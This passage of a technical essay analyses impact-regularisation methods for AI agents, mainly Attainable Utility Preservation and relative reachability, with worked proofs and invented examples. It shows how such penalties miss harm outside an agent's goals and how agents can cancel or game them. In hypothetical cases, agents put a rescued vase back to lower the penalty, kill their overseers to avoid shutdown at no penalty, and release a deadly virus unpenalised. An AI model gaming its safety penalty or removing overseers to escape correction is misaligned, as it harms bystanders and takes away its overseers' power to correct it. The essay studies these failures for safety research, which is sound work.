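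The choice of auxiliary goal also mattered more than we would expect from the idea of a common currency. When the researchers replaced the learned number with a random combination of the cells in view, AUP lost its advantage in the task of removing red cells, though it still avoided 48% of side effects where cells spawned at random. Adding auxiliary goals made performance worse. In the easiest building task, going from one goal to four raised the side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77 and cut the reward from 30.9 to 9.6. With eight goals, the agent got almost no reward. More goals had helped in the small grid worlds, and the researchers did not explain why the effect reversed.

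AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, which is a good result overall for a method that had no information about green cells. However, the researchers tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, and the size of the benefit varied with the set-up. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned 98% as much reward.

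### Why the tests favour AUP

In both sets of experiments, the things the agent might damage were part of what its auxiliary goals scored. In the small grid worlds, each random goal scored the whole board, including the crate. In SafeLife, the green cells appeared in the views that the autoencoder learned to compress, and the agent disturbed these cells by standing next to them or destroying them.

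*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* acknowledges that an agent's more distant effects may not show up in its auxiliary values. Turner later wrote that he expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for agents less capable than humans, when one person is in charge of one agent. He was less confident about agents without bodies and about effects on the other side of the world. Unlike a robot that bumps into things, a program that sends instructions to a distant water plant may not change what it can do next.

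The experiments also included no other agent with goals, and the SafeLife researchers did not assume one. Their "true" goal combined the agent's task with the wish to keep the green patterns, and they asked whether the agent remained able to achieve it. So the experiments tested whether one set of goals can stand in for another within a single agent. Neither set of experiments tested Shah's question, which is whether one agent's ability can stand in for another's.

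Turner has conceded much of this point. Victoria Krakovna, one of the inventors of relative reachability, objected that destroying every green pattern would be catastrophic for a person who cares only about green patterns, even if the agent never seeks power. Turner had already argued that SafeLife is a special case, because the agent can be seen as the only interface through which people act on a level. If the agent can no longer restore a pattern, people can't either, so preserving its abilities preserves theirs. He said that where exactly this kind of case ends is "a great question".

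A bomb-disposal robot in a sealed room is an interface in this sense. Its operators can affect the room only through the robot, so they lose any ability there that it loses. Outside the room, they can act without the robot, and it could take away their ability to do so without losing any of its own functions. The same is true of the people in the poisoned town, who never needed the warehouse agent to live their lives.

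### A later test with a person in it

Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, relies on the same two kinds of environment. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) run a test closer to Shah's question in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*. The setting comes from a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square and loses 0.01 for each step. It can smash vats, and in some levels a person is trapped inside one. It gets no reward for saving the person or sparing the vats.

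Tong and colleagues added a side-effect penalty computed, like AUP's, from the agent's own values for random rewards. They also tried a second term, in which the agent imagines itself in the other person's position. The agent can get stuck in a vat during training, so it has learned how much it would lose by getting stuck. The figures below are the shares of vats left intact and people rescued, averaged over the last 100 training runs.

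| Level and measure | Task reward only | With side-effect penalty | With penalty and perspective-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic level: vats intact | 1.3% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Basic level: people rescued | 98.7% | 0.3% | 99.8% |
| Detour level: vats intact | 97.3% | 100% | 51.9% |
| Detour level: people rescued | 3.5% | 0% | 99.7% |

In the basic level, the agent without a penalty rescued almost everyone by accident, because the occupied vat stood on its shortest route. With the side-effect penalty, it stopped smashing vats and so stopped rescuing people. Judged by the agent's own values, the person's release was worth too little to offset the loss of a vat. Once the agent also valued the situation from the person's position, it smashed the occupied vat, and in the detour level it took a longer route to avoid breaking an empty one. Leaving the person in the vat is not unpenalised harm by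 the definition used here, since the person would have stayed there if the agent had done nothing. The experiment is not an exact replication of AUP, but it separates the agent's ability from someone else's, which the earlier experiments did not.

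## Harm to things the agent's model or goals leave out

In the vat experiment, the agent could see the vat with the trapped person inside. But an agent could also harm many people who never enter its calculations. AUP computes the penalty from a model of the world and a list of auxiliary goals, so the agent can destroy whatever these leave out without changing the penalty.

### Three kinds of omission

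A feature may be missing from the agent's model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but drives through a puddle without slowing down and soaks the people beside the road. If its model has no variable for whether pedestrians are wet, the car cannot distinguish soaking them from leaving them dry.

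A feature may also be in the model but missing from the auxiliary goals. The warehouse agent could predict every death in the poisoned town, but its goals concerned only shelves and a loading bay. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect. A robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches.

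Finally, a thing may be permanently out of the agent's reach. Suppose a space probe leaving Earth can drop its spent booster over the sea or over a city, and one of its auxiliary goals gives a point for each photograph it takes in the city's streets. Both the model and the goal include the city, but the probe can never return, so it can earn no points whether or not the city survives. If the goal instead gave a point for every step at which the city was standing, wherever the probe was, destroying the city would reduce the points the probe could earn. Distance therefore removes the penalty only if the goals reward the agent for interacting with a thing or observing it.

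Better information can add a missing feature to the model, but this helps only if the feature affects how well the agent can achieve its auxiliary goals.

### Why the penalty is exactly zero

Write the state of the world as a pair (x, z). Let x contain everything that the auxiliary goals score and everything that influences it, and let z contain the rest, including the victims. This involves two assumptions:

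1. Every auxiliary reward depends on x alone, so it has the form rᵢ(x).
2. x evolves without regard to z. The chance of each next value x′ depends only on the current x and the action a.

The task's own reward may still depend on z, so the agent can have a reason to change it.

Value iteration, a standard method for computing attainable utility, starts with the guess V₀ = 0 for every state and improves it in rounds:

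Qₖ₊₁(x, z, a) = rᵢ(x) + γ × (expected Vₖ of the next state)

Vₖ₊₁(x, z) = the largest Qₖ₊₁(x, z, a) over all actions a

V₀ is zero everywhere, so it does not depend on z. If Vₖ does not depend on z, its expected value at the next step depends only on x and a, because they determine the probability of each x′. The reward rᵢ(x) does not depend on z either, so neither Qₖ₊₁ nor its maximum Vₖ₊₁ does. By induction, this is true in every round. Because γ is below 1, Qₖ converges to the true attainable utility Qᵢ, so Qᵢ does not depend on z.

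An action may change z but let x develop exactly as it would if the agent did nothing (the no-op). Every auxiliary goal then has the same Qᵢ for both the action and the no-op, so the penalty is zero for any λ. Comparing the two futures many steps later also gives zero, because x has the same probability distribution in both at every step. More generally, any two actions with the same effect on x carry the same penalty, whatever they do to z.

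Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant. Here x records whether the coolant tank is full, while z records the stored waste gas and whether the people of a nearby village are alive. The only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step at which the tank is full, and γ is 0.9. The agent can wait, fill the tank in one step, or vent the gas and kill the whole village. Value iteration gives these figures:

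| Round | Tank full, villagers alive | Tank full, villagers dead | Tank empty, villagers alive | Tank empty, villagers dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
| Limit | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

If the tank is empty, waiting for one step gives the goal a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Venting the gas also gives 8.1, so AUP doesn't penalize it. Filling the tank is harmless, but it gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, so AUP applies a scaled penalty of (9 − 8.1)/8.1, or about 0.11.

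The proof does not show whether an agent would have a motive to harm the villagers, but a later section discusses a theorem that gives conditions under which optimisation drives neglected features to their minimum.

### When the harm reaches the agent slowly

The second assumption is rarely exactly true, since most things affect each other eventually. Suppose the villagers manufacture the coolant. After their deaths, the tank stays full for d steps, until the plant's stock runs out, and then stays empty. This removes every reward from step d onwards, a fraction γ^d of the goal's total value. With this single goal, the scaled penalty is also γ^d.

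The table uses two discount factors from the AUP experiments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* uses 0.97 for SafeLife, and the experiments in small grid worlds use 0.996.

| Steps before the agent loses anything | Scaled penalty at γ = 0.97 | Scaled penalty at γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | Less than a trillionth | 0.018 |

If each step lasts a second, 1,000 steps take less than 17 minutes. A real plant might not run short of coolant for months.

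The deaths may also have only a chance of ending the agent's ability to pursue the goal. If that chance is p at each step, the expected loss is γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)) of the total. With p at 1 in 10,000 and γ at 0.996, that is about 2.4%.

A larger λ can in principle restore the deterrent. But if the harmful plan earns 0.5 more task reward than a harmless one and has a scaled penalty of 0.018, λ would have to exceed roughly 28, and the limit is 1 in most of the grid worlds. Designers could instead raise γ so that later losses count for more, but the agent would then need a model that predicts accurately much further ahead.

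### Turner's case for looking inward

Turner considers it an advantage that the penalty depends on the agent's own abilities. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), he argues against measuring impact by how much the world has changed. Any such measure needs a list of what the world contains, and people revise their lists as they learn. But someone who temporarily forgot what everything is made of would, he predicts, find a $20,000 bonus just as significant as before. He concludes that impact concerns what agents can attain. An AUP agent examines its own abilities, so it does not need to share human categories such as "car" or "vase".

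He also argues that rearranging stars nobody can ever reach would be a huge physical change but would make no difference to us. Relative reachability would penalise it heavily, because the agent could no longer reach any state with the stars in their old positions. AUP would not penalise it if the auxiliary goals did not involve the stars. Kaj Sotala, commenting on TurnTrout's post, similarly says that moving a pile of money from the moon to Alpha Centauri has little impact on him, because he can't reach it in either place.

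The (x, z) proof shows that AUP ignores the stars because their positions are part of z. The proof applies equally to the villagers, because it does not depend on whether anyone cares about z. The stars are out of everyone's reach, but the villagers' lives matter to the villagers. To ignore the stars and still count the harm to the village, a penalty would have to depend on whose abilities a change affects, and AUP measures only the agent's. Relative reachability would count the deaths if its model included the villagers, but for the same reason that it counts changes to the stars.

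The argument about categories has a similar weakness. Turner adds that categories are fine if they can represent what their user cares about, but that they cannot be ridiculous, such as treating everything as a single state. This condition is sensible for people judging what matters to themselves, but an AUP agent's categories need only represent what its auxiliary goals require. At the chemical plant, the agent's model could meet the condition even if it treated a living village and a dead one as the same state.

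Another commenter, Ricardo Meneghin, expected any useful agent to have a suitable model anyway. He argued that such an agent would ignore the air it displaces, but that its model would give people a lot of weight if they were so important that it might need to kill them. This is a good reason to expect the agent to have detailed models of overseers, rivals and anyone else who could obstruct it. The argument doesn't apply to villagers who can neither help nor hinder the agent, and a detailed model doesn't change the agent's auxiliary goals.

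### Whether random goals cover everything

Designers could try to cover z by drawing auxiliary goals at random over the full state, as Turner and colleagues did in the small grid worlds. The first assumption then fails, so the penalty is no longer exactly zero, but it may still be tiny. Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of N situations x, and a random goal gives each combination of x and z an independent score between 0 and 1. While the villagers are alive, the goal is worth the best of N scores per step. After they die, it is worth the best of N different scores. The expected gap between the two best scores is

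2N / ((N + 1)(2N + 1))

This is 0.087 when N is 10 and about 0.001 when N is 1,000. With many options, both best scores are close to 1, so the deaths hardly change what the agent can achieve.

A goal with a separate term for the villagers' survival would avoid this problem, but someone would have to decide to include that term. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful impact measure probably has to depend on human values.

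Random goals over the full state also require a full description of the world. Outside small simulations, designers would have to compute rewards from what the agent observes, and harm that the agent never sees need not affect such rewards. Even harm it does see may barely reduce the reward it can attain. Discussing AUP, Turner considered random goals that score the pixels in an agent's view. If someone paints part of a wall yellow, the agent can still do almost as well on a goal that gives yellow pixels low scores, because it can look elsewhere. Turner counted this in AUP's favour because the paint is trivial, but the agent could look away from a dead body just as easily.

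A reader of the 2018 post proposed a more extreme case. The agent stops observing for an hour, during which a helper kills everyone and replaces them with robots that behave as the people would have. If the agent's later observations are what they would have been had the people lived, the deaths make no difference to any goal based on those observations.

Learned encodings can discard even more information. In SafeLife, the researchers shrank each view and converted its colours to brightness before the encoder compressed it into a single number. The auxiliary reward therefore contained no direct information about which cells were green, although the researchers scored the green cells. AUP still reduced side effects, presumably because destroying a pattern also changes the image's brightness.

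Some recent designs discard information deliberately. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) trains a world model, a learned simulator in which an agent can plan, to filter each image before encoding it. The training discourages the model from using much of the image and encourages it to keep whatever helps predict the agent's own actions. This makes the agent more robust to distracting backgrounds, but the filter may also remove a bystander whose movements reveal nothing about the agent's actions.

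The other evidence supports the same conclusion. *StarWM* (2026), which uses a similar training signal, reports that the signal gives weak guidance about passively moving objects and delayed effects of actions. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a world model trained to reconstruct only a masked region reproduced the agent sharply but blurred everything outside the mask. An AUP penalty computed inside such a model would have the same gaps, although these experiments did not involve AUP or harm to people. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a compressed model may keep enough detail for good average reward and still lose the detail an agent needs to foresee a hazard.

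### Research on incomplete models

Saisubramanian and colleagues regard incomplete models as inevitable. Designers cannot foresee every side effect, people may use a system in places that differ from where it was tested, and preferences vary between people and cultures. In South Korea, for example, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, mistaking it for dust. The problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

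Their survey points out that AUP assumes the agent represents the world well enough to calculate the changes that AUP penalises. The method therefore does not directly apply where the agent's representation differs from the world. The survey also notes that existing methods generally target side effects that are significant but not safety-critical, so their success is limited evidence that they would prevent catastrophes.

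One alternative is to protect every feature whose importance is uncertain. The survey describes a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent first looks for a plan that changes none of these features. If there is no such plan, it asks a person which of them it may change. This would help with a feature that the agent models but cannot evaluate, such as the scratch on the wall, but it cannot protect a feature that the model lacks.

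In earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent learns a penalty for side effects from people's reports, which may be its only way of detecting them. It can then avoid the actions that led to the reports. But the method puts the task first and reduces side effects only within a set allowance, so Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it unsuitable for safety-critical harm. It also requires someone to notice and report the harm, and in a catastrophe the report may come too late.

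In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) have people modify the agent's surroundings instead of its model. If a robot may dirty a rug by pushing a box over it, someone could roll up the rug first. This works for hazards people can anticipate in places they control.

### Agents that ask about missing features

An agent could also ask people what it has overlooked. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes an agent that chooses the format of its questions to suit the situation. The paper reports fewer side effects in four simulated domains.

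Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address how a robot can tell which features its teacher has neglected. Suppose a person demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee, always keeping it upright but carrying it past a laptop at widely varying distances. The variation may mean that the distance doesn't matter, or that the person was concentrating on the cup. The robot compares the variation with what it would expect if the person had been attending to the distance, then names the doubtful feature and asks for more demonstrations.

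In a study with 12 people, demonstrations that followed such an explanation raised the normalised score of the learned reward by 0.021 on average, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The gain is small. The study also did not test detection, because the researchers always gave the robot the correct feature to name.

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), replaces extra demonstrations with a choice between two movements that differ in the feature in doubt. In simulation, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. But a language model first classifies some features as irrelevant, and the robot initially assumes these have almost no importance. When the robot tells people which features to focus on, it interprets their answers as if they had ignored all the others, so the answers cannot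 correct its assumption about a feature that the language model wrongly classified as irrelevant.

Both systems also start from a given list of candidate features, so they can detect that a listed feature was neglected but not that a feature is missing from the list. The robot asks the person teaching it, who may know nothing about a distant village either.

Agents built on language models don't need a fixed list, because they can ask about anything they can put into words, but they have trouble knowing when to ask. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) finds that agents trained to use software tools ask plenty of questions but don't know which requirement of a task is still open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models systematically fail to tell when a user's stated preferences determine what to do and when they don't.

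Agents may also fail to use relevant information they come across unprompted. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the agents' environments. In AppWorld, a test of operating everyday apps, the agents saw documentation offering the solution in over 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%.

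## Losses cancelled by equal gains or hidden by substitutes

Adding the missing people to an agent's model and goals doesn't guarantee a penalty for harming them. The harm may lower the agent's ability in one way and raise it in another, or it may destroy something the agent has a good replacement for. Whether such a loss affects the penalty depends on how the method combines the changes.

Krakovna and colleagues write AUP and relative reachability as two versions of one formula:

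Penalty = Σₓ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current))

The sum runs over goals x, each with weight wₓ. Vₓ(current) is the agent's attainable utility for goal x after its action, and Vₓ(baseline) is its attainable utility for that goal in the baseline. The function f converts each difference d = Vₓ(baseline) − Vₓ(current) into a penalty. AUP uses the absolute value, f(d) = |d|, so a gain counts as much as a loss of the same size. Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), which keeps losses and sets gains to zero.

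A loss can disappear at three points in this calculation. V may stay the same because the agent's best plan is as good as before. Designers may add up the differences before applying f, so gains on some goals offset losses on others. Or the agent may lower the penalty later by bringing the world back towards the baseline.

### Substitutes within one goal

Attainable utility is the value of an agent's best plan, so losing a worse plan doesn't change it. Suppose an agent delivers parcels by either of two valley roads, one worth 10 for its delivery goal and the other worth 9. Each road runs through a village, and flooding the village closes the road. If the agent floods the village on the road worth 9, its best plan is still worth 10 and the penalty is zero. Flooding the other village lowers its attainable utility by 1, however many people drown. If that flood also creates a boat route worth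 10, attainable utility stays at 10 and the penalty is again zero. Both versions of f turn a difference of zero into a penalty of zero, so the choice of f doesn't matter when attainable utility is unchanged.

The more substitutes an agent has, the less protection each one gets. Suppose any one of ten towns can supply everything the agent needs. The agent can ruin nine of them, one at a time, without losing attainable utility. Uncertainty protects the towns a little, because each spare supplier then raises the chance that the agent gets its supplies. If each town has an independent 10% chance of failing to deliver, a goal that would be worth 10 with certain supplies is worth 10 × (1 − 0.1ⁿ) with n towns. Losing one of two towns lowers that value by 0.9, losing one of three lowers it by 0.09, and losing one of ten lowers it by nine billionths.

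Relative reachability avoids this problem because it treats each state of the world as a separate goal. Every state in which the ruined town still stands is now out of reach, and the other nine towns don't change that. Designers of an AUP agent could get a similar effect by giving it ten goals, one for each town, instead of the general goal of being supplied. They would then have to know which things need their own goal. The agent would also incur penalties for harmless replacements, such as scrapping an old lorry after buying a new one.

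### One vase or a hundred

The simplest reachability penalty hides losses because any irreversible act brings it to its maximum of 1, and further losses cannot raise it. Krakovna and colleagues define the penalty as 1 − R, where R is γⁿ if the agent needs n steps to return to the baseline state and 0 if it can never return.

They tested this penalty on a board like Options, where an agent taking the shortest route gets a box stuck in a corner. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It could later push the box back, but it would then be on the other side of the box, so it could not restore the original state exactly. Both routes therefore carried the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of these experiments and the AUP ones, notes that no choice of baseline can correct this fault.

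Relative reachability and AUP both passed the box test, but relative reachability has a milder form of the same weakness. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and the time the agent takes to reach a state doesn't matter. While all the vases are intact, the agent can reach any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Breaking one vase puts half of them out of reach, and breaking a second removes another quarter. After k breakages the penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase, 0.999 for ten and almost exactly 1 for a hundred. The penalty for breaking every vase is therefore less than twice the penalty for breaking one. AUP with one auxiliary goal per vase would penalise a hundred breakages a hundred times as heavily as one, but it would require someone to list the vases.

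### Gains on some goals and losses on others

Suppose an action lowers an agent's attainable utility by 1 on each of five goals and raises it by 1 on each of five others, and every weight is 1. AUP uses absolute values, so its penalty is 10. Counting only the losses gives a penalty of 5. If designers add the differences first, the total is 0 before f is applied.

AUP and relative reachability avoid this mistake, but some related measures, such as empowerment, do not. Empowerment measures an agent's control over its surroundings, roughly the number of different outcomes it can reliably bring about. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising a fall in empowerment, but saw that an agent could lose access to one state and gain access to another without changing its empowerment. For example, it might replace a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase and incur no penalty for destroying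 the vase.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes a similar problem with physical quantities. An agent controls a plant that can make its product through several chemical reactions, and the penalty depends on the total mass of waste. The agent has a reason to choose a reaction that produces little waste, even if most of that waste is toxic and another reaction would release only harmless gases. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't solve this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of a toxic release.

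Sometimes, however, gains should cancel losses. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that doesn't yet know its true goal. At each step there is a fixed chance p that a person will reveal it. The agent does best by maximising

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × average over goals of [V(baseline) − V(s)]

where R̄(s) is the average reward of the possible goals in state s. This formula has no f. If each of ten goals is equally likely to be the true one, losing 1 on five and gaining 1 on the other five leaves the agent's prospects unchanged on average, so the penalty should be zero.

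The result assumes that when the person reveals the goal doesn't depend on the agent's actions, an assumption that a catastrophe would violate. In the model, killing the person would not prevent the announcement, so the formula includes no penalty for losing the chance of correction. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that a real agent might stop people from correcting it.

### Undoing an effect later

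An agent can also make a change and later undo it, as when it rescues the vase from the conveyor belt and then puts it back to match the inaction baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' test, the rescue earns 50 points. Suppose the agent then loses 1 point for each step the vase stays intact, with 15 steps left after the rescue. It ends with 50 − 15 = 35 points if it leaves the vase alone, but 50 − 3 = 47 if it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks three steps later.

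An agent without a penalty scored 0.98 in this test, where 1 is the best result and 0 means the vase ends up broken. With the inaction baseline, every absolute-value penalty led the agent to put the vase back, causing damage it would hardly ever have done without the penalty. The same incentive could be deadly if the agent's task were to pull miners out of a flooding shaft. The miners are dead in the baseline, so the agent could lower its later penalties by sending them back.

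The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because the rescued vase becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the agent loses 5 points each time it moves the vase off the belt or back onto it. The agent ends with 45 points if it stops after the rescue and 40 if it puts the vase back on the belt and it breaks.

In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proved more generally that no later act can reduce the penalties from earlier ones. Each step adds an absolute value, which is never negative, so the total cannot fall. The agent also has to keep a record of that total, because if penalties only affected the choice of future plans, it would in effect start afresh at every step. After bad luck, it might press a button many more times than it would ever have planned. Turner therefore counted past penalties against any plan that involves further action.

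The protection depends on the agent's effects occurring in separate steps. If one step lowers a goal's value by 3 and the next raises it by 3, the penalties add up to 6, but if a single action does both, the penalty is 0. Turner pointed out that dividing a plan into finer steps can never lower the total penalty, but this doesn't help when one event has both effects.

Including later effects in the penalty can let gains cancel some losses again. To catch slow effects, Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average of each goal's value over all later steps before applying f. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first step has half the weight and all the steps after it share the other half. An action that lowers a goal's value by 1 at the first step and raises it by 1 at every step after that therefore gets no penalty. If f were applied before averaging, the penalty would be 1 with absolute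 values and 0.5 with losses only. Turner's 2018 version reduces this problem by calculating immediate and long-term penalties and using the larger.

Preventing agents from undoing their effects also has a drawback, because some effects ought to be undone. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent should reverse changes that were only a means to its task, such as a door left open on the way to the shops, and keep changes that were the purpose of the task, such as the rescued vase. Naiff and Goel also think some short-term reversal is desirable, but they warn against reversing changes made long ago, since people may have based decisions on them.

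In later work, Krakovna proposed allowing all reversals and rewarding the agent as long as the task remains done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might also encourage the agent to ignore the side effects of a finished task, that many tasks have no final state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They consider the problem unsolved.

### A mass death that leaves the agent's ability unchanged

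In an invented example, an agent runs a factory and has one auxiliary goal, which is worth 15 if the agent stays on. Its overseers have a 20% chance of switching it off, so its attainable utility is 0.8 × 15 = 12. The agent can speed up production by releasing a gas that kills everyone in the region. With no one left to switch it off, its attainable utility would rise to 15, but the deaths of its suppliers would lower it back to 12. The penalty is zero because the agent's attainable utility is unchanged.

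Either effect alone would have carried a penalty. Removing the risk of shutdown gives a scaled penalty of 3/12 = 0.25, and losing the suppliers while the risk remains gives 0.2. To see how the two combine, let q be the chance of shutdown if the agent does nothing, and let m be the share of the goal's value that it loses along with the victims. If the deaths remove the whole risk of shutdown, then:

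Penalty / Scale = |q − m| / (1 − q)

The number of deaths doesn't appear in this formula, and further destruction can lower the penalty. If q is 0.2 and the agent kills its overseers but loses only 5% of its supplies, the scaled penalty is about 0.19. If it then destroys suppliers until m reaches 0.2, the penalty for the whole act falls to zero.

### Would an agent find such a plan?

Exact cancellation should rarely happen by chance, but near cancellation need not be rare. Suppose a harmful act is equally likely to change a goal's value by any amount between −3 and 3. The chance that the change is within 0.1 of zero is 1 in 30. If the agent had ten goals and the changes were independent, the chance that all ten changes were this small would be about 1 in 590 trillion.

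However, AUP relies on a positive correlation between the agent's abilities to achieve different goals. If the correlation is perfect, cancelling the change in the agent's ability to achieve one goal cancels it for all ten, and the chance is 1 in 30 again. An agent that compared 300 such harmful plans would find about ten with almost no penalty.

Goals that respond differently to the same event give better protection. Suppose the factory agent has two goals, each worth 15 if it stays on, and the deaths reduce the value of one by 10% and the other by 30%. The first goal's value still rises from 12 to 13.5, while the second's falls from 12 to 10.5. The changes add up to zero, but their absolute values add up to 3, for a scaled penalty of 3/24 = 0.125.

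An agent trained to maximise its task reward minus a penalty has an incentive to offset losses with equal gains, because doing so lowers the penalty. With a penalty weight λ of 0.67, avoiding a scaled penalty of 0.25 adds about 0.17 points, which is a lot when the whole task earns 1. Turner acknowledged in 2018 that impact measures implicitly reward an agent for reducing its penalty.

The conveyor-belt agents learned to put the vase back by trial and error, over 10,000 runs in a tiny world, which is modest evidence that training can find such strategies. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that makes itself unable to go to a red button. The robot had no interest in going there, so it gives up nothing it wants, but it changes the ability against which the method measures its later acts. These cases concern changes over time, so they are weaker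 evidence about a single act with opposing effects. Still, a capable planner that compares many plans by their penalties would probably choose such an act if it were available and useful for the task.

Turner proposed a check called intent verification, which heavily penalises any action that doesn't make the agent's task more attainable than doing nothing would. This should discourage actions taken only to lower the penalty. It would not prevent the gas release, because the release also speeds up production.

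### What counting only losses changes

Counting only losses doesn't help in the original factory example, because the gain and the loss cancel within V before f applies. Across goals, it prevents gains from offsetting losses, but absolute values already do that. It improves on absolute values by removing one incentive for destruction. Under AUP, an agent that has gained 3 can lower its penalty by losing 3. If gains carry no penalty, the agent can't lower its penalty by destroying its suppliers, although it may still look for a gain to balance a loss.

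Counting only losses also stops the penalty from discouraging improvements. Tong and colleagues did this in their vat experiment because they wanted to punish only actions with negative effects. In the conveyor belt task, an agent penalized with a version of relative reachability that counted only losses and ignored delays did not return the rescued vase to the belt, even with the inaction baseline. The agent could have put the vase back at any time, so taking it off the belt carried no penalty to cancel.

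If the penalty counts only losses, the agent can free itself from human control without a penalty, as Turner and colleagues found on their Correction board. Krakovna and colleagues got the same result for loss-only AUP with the inaction baseline. If the factory agent killed its overseers but spared its suppliers, its scaled penalty would be 0.25 under AUP and zero if only losses counted.

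## Penalties on power gains alone and the escaped virus

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents that penalises only gains in ability, the opposite of a loss-only penalty. This agent-reward version measures ability by how well the agent could pursue its own primary goal. If his catastrophic convergence conjecture is right, keeping the agent from gaining power should be enough to prevent catastrophe. But the agent then incurs no penalty for harm that brings it no power, even if that harm kills many people.

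### Why Turner dropped the auxiliary goals

Turner started with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for each step the agent is switched on. He thought this was a fairly good proxy for power, because gathering resources, avoiding shutdown and taking over the world would all help the agent stay on. He expected the penalty to cover all the classic catastrophe scenarios if designers compared the agent's prospects a week after acting with its prospects after a week of waiting.

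A very capable agent might still find a way around the penalty. Turner imagined an agent that builds a machine to watch the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts pursuing survival alone, the machine holds the agent's chances of survival at their original level. The agent's measured ability to survive therefore stays the same, while its ability to pursue its primary goal can grow without limit.

An agent seeks power to achieve its own goal, so Turner measured its power by its ability to achieve that primary goal, R. The agent can't get better at achieving R without this measure rising. He added that the penalised reward is never larger than R, because the penalty only subtracts from it. The agent's attainable utility for R is therefore an upper limit on what it can attain under the penalty, and designers can restrict what it attains by lowering that limit. He acknowledged that an agent could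 still move closer to the limit, but didn't think this was a big problem.

### Building the formula

Turner first put the primary goal in place of the auxiliary goals in the ordinary AUP penalty, which gives

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, no-op)| / Q(s, no-op)

where Q is now the action value for R. But Q(s, a) includes the reward that the agent collects immediately, so this formula penalises the agent for doing its task. Turner wanted to penalise only the ability it has afterwards. His second change was to drop the immediate reward and compare the agent's prospects from the next state onwards:

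Δ(s, a) = (expected V after a) − (expected V after the no-op)

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is safe only if the agent can safely maximize its reward at each individual step.

The third change removed the penalty on losses:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × max(Δ(s, a), 0) / Q(s, no-op)

Turner reasoned that an agent pursuing R already has a motive to protect its own prospects. He also didn't want to discourage the many cautious plans that lower those prospects, for example by using up a one-off opportunity for reward. He changed the denominator too, to deal with agents whose ability hardly ever changes, but the calculations below keep the old one.

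### Krakovna's example

Krakovna disputed this version's premise that power is the main route to catastrophe. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. She thought a very capable AI could trigger such events fairly easily, because the world is fragile.

In her example, people give a general-purpose AI the task of developing a new virus in a synthetic biology lab, and it earns reward for designing such viruses. It accidentally lets one escape, and the resulting pandemic kills most or all life on the planet. The AI is not seeking power, and the pandemic may not help it design more viruses. In that case, the agent-reward version would not penalise it for causing the pandemic, but would penalise it for reading biology textbooks, because they would make it better at designing viruses.

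Suppose, using invented numbers, that γ is 0.9 and the agent could earn 1 point at every step after reading the textbooks, so its attainable utility would then be 10. Reading takes one step. Before reading, the agent can earn 0.5 points from an experiment with the lab's air filter on, or 0.6 with it off because the work goes faster. Switching the filter off also releases the virus. The agent's best plan is to read first, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it does nothing for a step, it can still follow that plan afterwards, so Q(s, no-op) is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

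| Action | Attainable utility afterwards | Change | Scaled penalty on gains and losses | Scaled penalty on gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the textbooks | 10 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Release the virus, lab unaffected | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release the virus, 50% chance that the lab closes | 4.5 | −4.5 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Release the virus, lab certain to close | 0 | −9 | 1.11 | 0 |

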